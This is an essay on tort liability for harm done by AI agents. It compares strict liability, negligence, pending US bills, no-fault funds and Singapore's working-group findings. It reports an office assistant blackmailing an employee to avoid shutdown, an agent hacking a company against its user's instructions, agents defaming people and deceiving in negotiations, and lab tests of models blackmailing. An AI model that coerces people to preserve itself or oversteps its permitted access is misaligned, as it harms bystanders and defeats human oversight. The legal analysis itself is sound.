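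Under the bill, a "deployer" is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, which includes both the small firm and the company selling the assistant. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A modification would be substantial only if it changed the system's purpose, function, design or use and the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Connecting an office assistant to office email would not qualify. The company selling the assistant might also be a developer, because the bill defines developers to include anyone who designs or codes an AI system.

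If the developer was in court and able to pay, a judge would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer that had neither modified nor misused the system. The federal case against the small firm would probably end there, even if the firm had carelessly given the agent access to every mailbox. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so the employee might still have a state negligence claim against the firm, subject to workers' compensation. The bill would also bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights or unreasonably limit its liability.

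Congress has not enacted the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so a new version would need another lead sponsor.

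## The view that the developer should pay even without fault

Some lawyers and campaigners think a developer should pay the people its model threatens even if it was as careful as any court could require. Such a developer's model would still threaten some people, because even training on ethical reasoning left about one-seventh of the misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments. Those people would have no negligence claim against the developer and, in many states, no claim for a defective design either.

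### The case for liability without fault

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, should pay for harm their models cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. He compares them to people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers. Someone whose blasting throws rubble onto a passer-by, for example, has to pay however careful they were. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a much longer article, mainly criticizes current American law for requiring provable negligence and for greatly restricting punitive damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish and deter.

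The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is also mainly concerned with proof. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) says that a few companies hold all the records of design, training and safety decisions, and that "victims can't prove what they can't see." A court can order a developer to hand over documents, but the employee would then need experts to interpret them, and a $150,000 claim does not pay for many. Under strict liability, most of those documents would be irrelevant.

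Weil's other main argument is that a developer that pays for all the harm its models do has an incentive to reduce all of it, including harm that no regulator has thought about. In an exchange with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier that LawAI published, Weil adds that liability does not require people to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because developers will pay little if it turns out to be fairly safe.

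Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also considers existing tort law flexible enough to deal with AI, but thinks the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws. Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that Weil is more pessimistic, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable".

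The Trump administration also favours making developers pay, but under existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that this law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Existing law mostly requires fault or a defect, so their position is closer to the one in the previous section.

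### How the two rules change a developer's choices

An example with invented numbers makes the argument about incentives easier to judge. As before, the developer's two million customers have 200 episodes a year, each causing a loss of $150,000. Training that costs $5 million a year would prevent six in seven of them. The developer's engineers also know of a second safeguard, which detects the tendency inside the model. It would cost another $1 million and halve the remaining episodes. Nobody outside the laboratory knows that this safeguard is possible, so no court would call the developer careless for leaving it out.

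| Safeguards | Yearly harm to victims | Developer's cost under negligence | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| Training | $4.3m | $5m | $9.3m |
| Training and detection | $2.1m | $6m | $8.1m |

(The first row assumes that every victim sues and wins. Under negligence they probably could, since the missing training would have prevented most of the threats.)

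Both rules lead the developer to pay for the training, but only strict liability leads it to add the detection method. Under negligence, its liability is already zero, so it gains nothing by spending the extra $1 million. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for precautions that outsiders don't know about, and a field this new probably has many of them.

Strict liability also affects which customers the developer accepts. Suppose debt collectors, whose AI agents spend all day in disputes, bring in $200,000 of profit a year and cause $500,000 of harm even with both safeguards. A careful developer would keep these customers under a negligence rule, because it wouldn't be liable for the harm. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, so it would have to charge them more or drop them.

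But these results depend on victims recovering their losses. If less than about 47% of the remaining harm led to a payment, the developer would save less than $1 million by adding the detection method and would leave it out. Some victims never learn that an agent was involved, and others won't sue. The advantage of strict liability would also disappear if courts awarded only the $15,000 for treatment, which is a tenth of the harm. To create the full incentive, a legislature would have to let victims recover for distress and lost pay too.

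### The rule for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts could impose strict liability without a new statute if they accepted Weil's comparison with dynamite. The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine. A person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage its escape causes, however careful they were. Deven Desai, a business law professor, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that AI programs probably fit the American version of this rule. Desai's clearest example is a company that loses control of software it meant to keep in an isolated test environment. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours applying the rule, because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

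Under section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a judge weighs six factors to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. No single factor is decisive, and an activity can qualify without meeting all of them.

| Factor | Blasting near houses | Releasing a model for office agents |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Yes | Low for each customer, but near certain across two million |
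| Harm likely to be great | Death, wrecked buildings | Usually moderate, with a possibility of catastrophe |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Yes | Yes, on the published training results |
| Not a matter of common usage | Few people blast | Few companies train models, but many people use them |
| Unsuitable place | Yes | Hardly applies to software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Depends on the project | Difficult to show for a useful product |

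The model clearly meets the third factor, which Weil and the Future of Life Institute emphasise. The case for the other factors is weaker, at least if the product is an ordinary office assistant. Desai points out that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it described extraordinary risks from its frontier models over many pages. A plaintiff could cite such statements as evidence on the first two factors, though a warning to investors about catastrophe is weak evidence about blackmail in an office.

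Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. "Everyone" includes the deployer and the small firm. If the firm had restricted the agent to the orders mailbox, the agent would never have found the secret, so the developer can argue that little risk remains when all three companies are careful.

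Another obstacle is that strict liability does not cover activities in common usage. Driving kills many people, but drivers are not strictly liable, because nearly everyone drives. Supporters of strict liability reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models. However, under a comment to section 20, supplying gas or electricity to most buildings in a town is in common usage even if only one company does it, because the pipes and wires are everywhere. Desai suggests arguing that "rogue AI" is not available to most people. That argument would fit an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory better than a product with 10,000 business customers.

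A judge would also have to decide whose activity was dangerous. American courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that make and sell handguns, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court also declined to apply it to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Posner wrote that activities, not substances, are abnormally dangerous, and thought negligence law could deal with leaks that careful maintenance would have prevented. The employee can fairly reply that the handgun cases are different because the small firm did not misuse the assistant.

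### Blasting and a threat to one employee

A person who blasts has to pay for one broken window as well as for a destroyed street, so the small number of victims is no obstacle by itself. The type of harm is a bigger problem. Section 20, like the rule for animals, covers only physical harm, which would leave out most of the employee's loss. (The English rule is narrower still. It protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury.)

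The harm must also result from the kind of risk that made the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm about two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to hold the blaster strictly liable, because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to flying debris and violent shaking, not the effect of noise on nervous animals.

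If a court decided that training frontier models was abnormally dangerous because they might help somebody build a biological weapon, the employee's claim would fail as the mink farmer's did, because blackmail is a different kind of harm. The claim would be stronger if the court decided that the danger was models pursuing their goals by harmful means nobody chose. Blackmail to avoid a shutdown is a fairly direct example of that. Still, a judge applying the present rule to an office assistant would probably refuse strict liability, mainly because such assistants are in common use and the rule requires a risk of physical harm. A new statute would therefore help people in the employee's position more than a new reading of section 20.

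### Weil's punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Strict liability does not fully deter harms too large for a developer to pay for, which worries Weil more than the employee's case. A developer whose model killed a million people could not pay for the harm, and no insurer would cover it. Liability beyond what the developer owns gives it no further reason to take care. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil attributes most of the expected harm from AI to catastrophes of this kind. He proposes making developers pay for that risk early, through punitive damages in smaller cases where they can still pay.

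Weil's example in *Your AI Breaks It?* is close to spontaneous coercion. An AI system has to run a trial of a risky new drug but cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and they suffer as a result. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages because the same failure in a more capable system might have been catastrophic.

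Another invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the developer's model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is

$10 trillion × 1/100,000 = $100 million

If courts divided that $100 million equally among the year's 200 victims, each would receive $500,000 on top of the $150,000 in compensation. Weil would instead make the award larger where the precautions that would have prevented the injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Blackmail an agent uses to stop a human from switching it off would presumably bring one of the largest awards.

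Nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe accurately. If it is 1 in 10,000, the additional award becomes $5 million, or 33 times the employee's loss, which would probably be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful. It held in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would include the possible victims of a future catastrophe. A supporter could reply that the award charges the developer for a risk it has already taken and does not punish it for injuries to strangers, but no court has accepted that argument for AI.

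Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes dropping that requirement for uninsurable risk and says state courts have the power to do so. Weil still called for changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

### The draft CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). The bill targets harm done by agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for people who have no contract with the developer to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the claim as one for damages against the developer.

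The draft would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so they would lose the main defence to a negligence claim. A developer could presumably still deny that its agent caused the harm. What the employee could recover from the developer would also depend heavily on whether distress and lost pay count as harm without an illness, and whether the developer could pay less because the small firm had been careless with the mailbox.

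The CLAIM Act is still a discussion draft, a text that a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Trahan had apparently not introduced it by early December 2026, and a new Congress begins in January. The main rival in the Senate, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, keeps a fault requirement. According to Stanciuc, it would hold a developer liable for not taking reasonable steps to restrict its models' hacking abilities. It would not help someone whom an agent had blackmailed with an email.

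### The model bill for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), published in July, is a template for state legislatures and has no legal force unless a state enacts it. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so plaintiffs would not have to argue that point under section 20. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

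The bill applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and only to catastrophic harm, which means at least one of these:

- 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The employee's claim alone falls far short of the threshold. The count of deaths and injuries can cover twelve months and include everyone harmed by one developer's models, so an employee with a serious physical illness could in principle be one of the 500. But the developer in the example causes only 200 threats a year, and many of the people threatened would suffer distress without physical illness.

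If several developers contributed to the model, for example because one built on another's work, each would be liable for the whole loss and could recover a share from the others. Deployers, operators and ordinary users would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue them under other law. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury, and a developer's terms of service could not force them into private arbitration.

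The institute has a companion bill for smaller harms, which it summarises in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The employee could bring a claim under that bill because it has no catastrophe threshold, but would have to prove that the model was defective. In separate advice to the US Senate, the Future of Life Institute proposed a middle course for advanced systems below the top tier, in which courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer proved otherwise.

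A Rhode Island bill, S0358, fits the employee's case much better. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the bill would make developers pay for injuries to people who were not using the system, if the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. What the office assistant did would be blackmail if a human did it, so the developer could be liable even if it had been very careful. The bill was in a state senate committee when AI Frontiers described it.

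### Useful products, careless operators and insurance

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would make useful software expensive or keep it off the market. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could end the software industry's dynamism, but concedes that users with little technical knowledge should not have to bear every risk. In the invented example, the effect on price is small, because the harm that remains with both safeguards in place is $2.1 million a year, or about a dollar per customer. Legal fees and unpredictable juries would add to that, and Weil's punitive damages could add far more. A developer also receives only part of the benefit its product brings to the public, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back products that would do more good than harm. That is a reason for caution about very broad rules, though the same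 argument applies to makers of other dangerous products.

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence for general-purpose models and would keep liability based mainly on fault. The advantage of negligence is that it lets a court examine each party's conduct, including the operator's. If the developer always pays, the small firm has less reason to spend ten minutes restricting its agent to the orders mailbox, which may prevent more harm than a good deal of training.

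The best reply is to make the developer strictly liable while keeping careless operators liable too. The model bill does this only in part. Victims could still sue the small firm for negligence, but they would have no reason to if the developer had already paid them in full. The bill also voids any contract clause that would make the firm reimburse the developer, though the developer could still charge more for agents with access to private mail or refuse to support them. The companion product bill handles this better because it can hold both developers and deployers liable and bases each one's share on its contribution to the harm.

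Insurance is difficult because one fault in a model can affect every customer at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 drivers can expect their accidents to be mostly unrelated, but a bad update could make 10,000 AI office assistants start threatening people in the same week. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) nevertheless recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and punitive damages for the risks that no insurer can cover. Weil would require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). This requirement amounts to a ban if no insurer will sell the policy, and current coverage is often limited. That matters less for threats to individual people, because a large developer could pay a few million dollars a year from its own funds.

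### Developers of open-weight models

Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. These developers can't control the copies and may earn nothing from them. Under the model bill, they would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or its descendants for five years after release. Someone with a modest computer could remove the safety training and owe nothing under the bill, because it covers only developers that have carried out very large training runs. The original developer might then have to pay for the resulting harm.

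The institute could answer that a developer chooses to publish a model knowing that it can never be recalled, and that the people later harmed by that choice had no say in it. The size threshold also exempts hobbyists and most small companies, and the word "foreseeable" gives open-weight developers a defence that their closed competitors lack. But people remove safety training so often that it would be hard to call this unforeseeable. A developer that expected to pay for the harm done by every copy altered this way would probably stop publishing its most capable models. Under Weil's theory, that would be a success if the harm from those copies exceeded their value, but nobody has good figures for either.

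## The view that liability should stay limited and other schemes should cover the rest

Some opponents of strict liability think a careful company should owe the victim nothing. They can still want the victim to receive something, since a fund, an insurer or a regulator could deal with the remaining losses.

To test this view, suppose all three companies in the running example were careful. The developer trained and tested its model well, the deployer supplied an approval screen, and the small firm restricted the agent to the orders mailbox. But a customer's message in that mailbox contained the employee's secret. The agent worded its threat so mildly that the manager approved it, and the employee still lost $150,000.

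### The case for leaving the loss where it falls

Tort law already leaves some innocent people without compensation. A driver who has a heart attack without warning and hits a pedestrian normally owes nothing in negligence, because a reasonable person would have driven that day too. The pedestrian has to rely on health insurance and savings. By the same reasoning, a company that could not have anticipated a threat from its AI agent had no reason to act differently, and making the company pay afterwards would not have protected the employee.

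Lawsuits are also an expensive way to move money. The two sides might spend $100,000 on lawyers and experts to move $150,000 from one blameless party to another. A company that can be liable for harms it cannot foresee doesn't know what price to charge or how much insurance to buy, so it may decide not to sell the product at all.

The argument is strong for a hobbyist or a small firm but weaker for a large developer. The driver did not choose to have a heart attack, whereas the companies chose to sell and use an agent that works with little supervision, because that saves labour. Unlike the employee, the developer can spread the loss over two million customers. The argument also assumes that nobody could have foreseen the threat, which is disputable now that developers have published tests in which models blackmail people.

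### What the Singapore working group concluded

Between March and May 2026, more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives discussed losses of this kind in a group convened by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises the group's views. The members included employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI, who did not speak for their employers.

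The group worked through an invented case. Alice tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to ask her before doing anything with a large impact. The file with her details is offline for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company that stores it. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered asking Alice but concluded that she would be asleep and the class would fill up. The hack disrupts the storage company and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

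The members thought that everyone in this story might have taken reasonable care. Most believed that existing law, mainly contract and negligence, could deal with many cases involving agents. But they left for further study the question of who should bear a loss that occurs despite proper safeguards. They also saw a difficulty with the duty of care, since a company that owed one to every stranger its agent might harm would owe one to everyone in the world.

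IMDA's considerations for whoever takes up the question include how clearly the companies disclosed what their agents might do, what their contracts and disclaimers say, what insurance they have, whether the risk falls on those who benefit, and whether somebody reasonably relied on the agent. Several of these suit a customer better than a bystander. The employee in the running example never read a disclosure, had no contract with the developer or the deployer, and did not choose to rely on the agent. Only the considerations about insurance and benefit help the employee.

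The members disagreed about strict liability. Some liked it because victims would not have to work out which company was at fault. Others objected that it would treat companies that invested in testing the same as companies that didn't. This is only partly right, because a developer whose model threatens fewer people has fewer claims to pay. As a compromise, the group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, to a maximum sum, or to losses within one or two steps of the defendant along the chain of companies. The employee is one step from the small firm but three from the developer.

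### Immunity in return for disclosure or an audit

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that a company that does not fear lawsuits has less to lose by being open about its safety work, so legislators can ask for disclosure or an outside audit in exchange for the protection.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act (*S. 2081*), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, is a narrow version. A developer would be immune only for errors that its product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the model's specification and a description of its training data, tests and limitations, and tell professionals clearly how it is known to fail. After discovering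 a new and material kind of failure, the developer would have 30 days to update these documents, and it would lose its immunity for harm that a late update caused. The immunity would never cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

The small firm only processes orders, so the act would not stop its employee from suing the developer. But if a law firm's agent threatened an opposing party while working on a client's case, the developer could be immune and the opposing party would have to sue the law firm. If the law firm had been careful too, the opposing party might receive nothing, because the act creates no fund.

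The act would give developers a reason to publish bad test results, and a lawyer who read them could keep the agent out of sensitive files. But a developer that had disclosed its agent's tendency to blackmail would have less reason to spend $5 million on training to reduce it. The recklessness exception might deter a developer from ignoring a severe problem but would not deter ordinary carelessness. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

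A California bill, SB 813, would give AI developers some protection from liability in return for an audit. In the May 2025 version that Haykel describes, the state attorney general would license private organisations to certify developers, and a certified developer would have a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. That defence would weaken the employee's best claim, which is for the illness. Haykel warns that the certifiers would need developers as customers and might compete for them by being lenient. An audit could also be out of date within weeks, and the riskiest developers might not apply for certification.

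Another version that Haykel considers would be much better for the employee. It would protect a certified developer only against claims by its own customers, who chose to use the product. Bystanders could still sue, so the employee, who never agreed to anything, would keep today's claim, including its problems with distress and lost pay.

### No-fault compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays people who have suffered a listed kind of harm, whether or not anyone was careless. Haykel points to three American schemes as possible models, though they differ a good deal in what they pay for.

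| Scheme | Who funds it | Can the victim sue? | Payment for distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine injury programme | Manufacturers, through a tax on each dose | Only after applying to the programme | Up to $250,000, usually only if the injury lasts over six months |
| No-fault car insurance | Drivers, through premiums | Usually only for serious injuries | Normally none |
| Oil spill fund | Mainly the oil industry, through a tax | Yes | None, but it can pay for lost earnings |

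A fund for AI agents could pay the employee fairly quickly, because the threatening email and the agent's logs would show what happened. A fund modelled on car insurance might cover the $15,000 for treatment and part of the lost pay. One modelled on the vaccine programme could also cover the $75,000 for distress if the illness lasted long enough. For someone like Scott Shambaugh, who did not know who ran the agent that attacked him, a fund might be the only source of money. But his harm was mainly to his reputation, so he would receive nothing unless the fund covered such harm.

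The fund in the example would need about $15 a year from each of the developer's two million customers to cover $30 million of annual harm, and more to cover its running costs. Haykel notes that nobody has the data to set a real charge, and suggests starting with trial funds in narrow areas such as unauthorised payments.

The bigger weakness is that a shared fund gives each developer less reason to prevent harm. Suppose ten developers of equal size split the cost of the fund equally, and one of them could spend $5 million on training that would prevent $25.7 million of harm a year. Its contribution would fall by only a tenth of that, or about $2.6 million, so it would save money by skipping the training. If membership were voluntary, the safest developers would also have a reason to leave, because they would be paying for harm caused by other developers' agents.

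The fund could charge each developer according to its record, as car insurers do. It could also copy the oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever is responsible. If the AI fund recovered money only from careless companies, a careful developer would pay only its share of the levy. Of all the schemes here, this probably fits limited liability best, because the employee is paid and careless companies still pay more.

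In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also favour strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors. They argue that a person's contribution often can't be separated from an agent's, so courts tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control. They would guarantee compensation in high-impact areas and protect companies that followed good procedures.

Their premise is doubtful for blackmail, because researchers can rerun a scenario with the operator's goal removed, as Anthropic did in its blackmail tests, and learn something about whose choices mattered. A scheme for high-impact areas might also exclude office email, which would leave the employee uncovered.

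### Safety regulation before release

Regulation can reduce harm even if victims never sue. A regulator could forbid a developer to sell a model for office work until its blackmail rate in tests fell below a set level. That rule could force the developer in the example to pay for the $5 million training. But the regulator could not require the detection method that only the developer's engineers know about, and the rule would not help the employee afterward, because fines normally go to the government.

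Much current American regulation concerns reporting after something has gone wrong. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, under essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition so far, so the blackmail of one employee almost certainly would not.

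The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which can include violations of fundamental rights. A threat to expose somebody's private life might qualify. The report would not compensate the employee, though it could provide evidence for a lawsuit.

### Legal personhood and a fund attached to the agent

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person that such proposals can confuse. The law creates some, such as companies, to arrange rights and liabilities among people, and merely recognises the existence of others, such as humans. Only the first kind matters for compensation, and Alexander and colleagues think the law may be able to manage today's liability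 cases without treating AI as a person.

If the office assistant were a kind of company, the employee could sue it and collect whatever money someone had put into it. To cover one loss like the employee's, each of the two million customers' agents would need $150,000, or $300 billion in total, to pay claims of $30 million a year. Insurance against the same claims would cost about $15 per agent per year before the insurer's expenses, so compulsory insurance would protect the employee just as well without making software a legal person.

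An agent with too little money could leave the employee worse off. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, and the developer and the small firm might claim similar protection. They would then have less reason to take care, because they could lose only the money they had put into the agent.

Personhood could help in one respect. An agent that was a legal person could commit a wrong, so English law could hold the small firm vicariously liable for it, even if the firm had been careful. But a legislature that wanted this result could simply make the firm liable by statute.

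### The European directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault caused what its system did. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, and it also promised simpler regulation generally. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year.

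The withdrawal matters most for harms that the EU's new product liability directive leaves out. An employee who suffers distress but has no diagnosed illness must rely on national law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have provided. That directive would not have helped if every company had been careful, because the employee would still have had to prove fault.

### The White House preference for existing liability law

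The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but it opposes immunity. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI laboratories of warning about extinction while asking the government to remove their liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that such a shield would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

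The difference matters if the developer was careless. With a safe harbour, the developer could defeat the claim by showing that it had met the conditions. Under the White House position, the employee could still sue for negligence but would face the usual difficulty recovering for distress and lost pay. The administration has not proposed a fund or a wider duty of care, so if all three companies had been careful, the employee would probably receive nothing in tort.

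In October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, told companies to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models, as Eastland reports. Taken literally, that would include the employee's distress and lost pay. But the statement created no right to sue, and the task force did not specify the consequences it threatened.

Accounts of the task force's meeting on 12 November differ. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes advice that federal agencies limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if the companies report incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes talks on encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Neither describes any limit on what a victim could claim in tort.

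The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also wants AI companies to be liable, but he rejects the idea that liability makes regulation unnecessary. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he even calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation. That is too strong, because an employee whose illness counts as bodily harm could already recover something from a careless company. But Marcus is right that the two can work together. A rule requiring the $5 million training would protect people who would never have sued, and a lawsuit could compensate some of the people the agent threatened despite the training.

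## Whether a threat that no human intended is a legal wrong

Most arguments about who should pay depend on the employee having a claim against somebody, and a court could find that there is none. A human who threatens to expose a secret unless a colleague obeys has committed blackmail, but the torts that fit blackmail best require someone to have intended the threat or its effect. In the example, nobody at the developer, the deployer or the small firm intended either. Negligence does not require intent, but it excludes much of the loss that a threat causes.

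### Extortion and intentional infliction of emotional distress

Extortion, the usual American legal term for blackmail, is mainly a crime. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant meant to use fear to get something. California courts also allow a civil claim, but mainly so that victims can get back money or property they handed over, and the employee handed over neither.

The agent may also be demanding something that extortion law doesn't cover. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), an investment manager sent anonymous emails to a lawyer for New York State's comptroller, threatening to reveal an alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended an investment. The US Supreme Court held that this was not extortion under the main federal statute, because a recommendation is not property that one person can obtain from another. Cancelling an agent's shutdown isn't property either. Some states have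 a separate crime of coercion for threats that force a person to do something, but that crime also requires intent.

Intentional infliction of emotional distress, the tort of causing severe distress by extreme and outrageous conduct, fits better. It grew partly out of cases about threats. In *State Rubbish Collectors Association v. Siliznoff* (1952), a trade association threatened to beat up a rubbish collector and wreck his truck unless he paid for a customer he had taken over. He fell ill with fright and missed several days of work. The Supreme Court of California let him recover damages for the distress, although nobody had touched him.

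A jury would probably find the office assistant's threat outrageous, but intent is harder to establish. A developer with two million customers may be practically certain that its model will threaten somebody this year, and the law normally treats someone who acts with that certainty as intending the result. However, a comment to section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits this rule to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small, local group. Without that limit, every carmaker would count as intending the accidents it knows some of its customers will have.

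Most American states also accept recklessness. Under section 2 of the Restatement, a person is reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and omit a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the risk that omitting it shows indifference. The small firm knew nothing about blackmail by AI agents, so its failure to spend ten minutes restricting the mailbox was careless but probably not reckless. A developer would be more likely to be found reckless if it had seen its model blackmail people in tests and then sold it for office work without a safeguard.

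Gervais and Nay make a similar argument about criminal law, where recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They would look for recklessness in the decision to release or deploy an agent rather than at the moment of harm. In their experiments, agents kept pursuing a goal despite repeated failures and used deception in negotiations. They think companies that know of such behaviour cannot credibly call the resulting harm an accident. They would also let courts infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided testing.

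In California, proving recklessness is not enough. In *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991), families sued funeral homes and crematoria that had mishandled their relatives' remains. The state's supreme court held that the outrageous conduct must be directed at the plaintiff or occur in front of a plaintiff who the defendant knows is present. Near certainty that the conduct would distress somebody did not suffice. The developer in the example had never heard of the employee, but the agent did aim its threat at the employee. The claim could therefore succeed if a court attributed the agent's conduct to a company, though the companies would fight that attribution hardest.

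### Assault, defamation and privacy

The tort of assault protects people who fear imminent physical contact. The office assistant threatened to reveal a secret, so the employee has no claim for assault even if a court treats the threat as intentional.

The employee's case does not fit defamation, which requires a false statement that reaches someone other than its subject. The employee's secret was true, and the agent wrote only to the employee. Defamation is more useful to people whom an agent smears. In Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), seven scholars, including a sitting justice of the California Supreme Court, imagined a personal agent that hears its owner complain about a coworker and posts damaging lies about the coworker on Twitter. They thought vicarious liability might supply precedents and were "not ready to reject" holding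 the agent itself responsible.

Scott Shambaugh's case came close to this five years later. If he is a private person, he would have to prove at least that a defendant was negligent about the truth of the details the agent invented. If a court considered him a public figure because of his role in a widely used project, he would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The operator denies having read the post before it was published, so it is hard to identify anyone who knew it was false.

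A Georgia court considered both standards in the first defamation suit over ChatGPT. The chatbot had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently and had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the error. The journalist had also seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and did not believe the story. Someone who finds an agent's blog through a search engine may see no such warning.

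Another tort, public disclosure of private facts, does cover true secrets, but normally only if the defendant reveals them to the public or a large group, which the office assistant only threatened to do.

### Intimidation and harassment in England

English law has a tort of intimidation. In *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), union officials told an airline that its draughtsmen would strike, in breach of contract, unless it removed Douglas Rookes, who had left the union. The airline dismissed him, and the House of Lords held that he could sue the officials.

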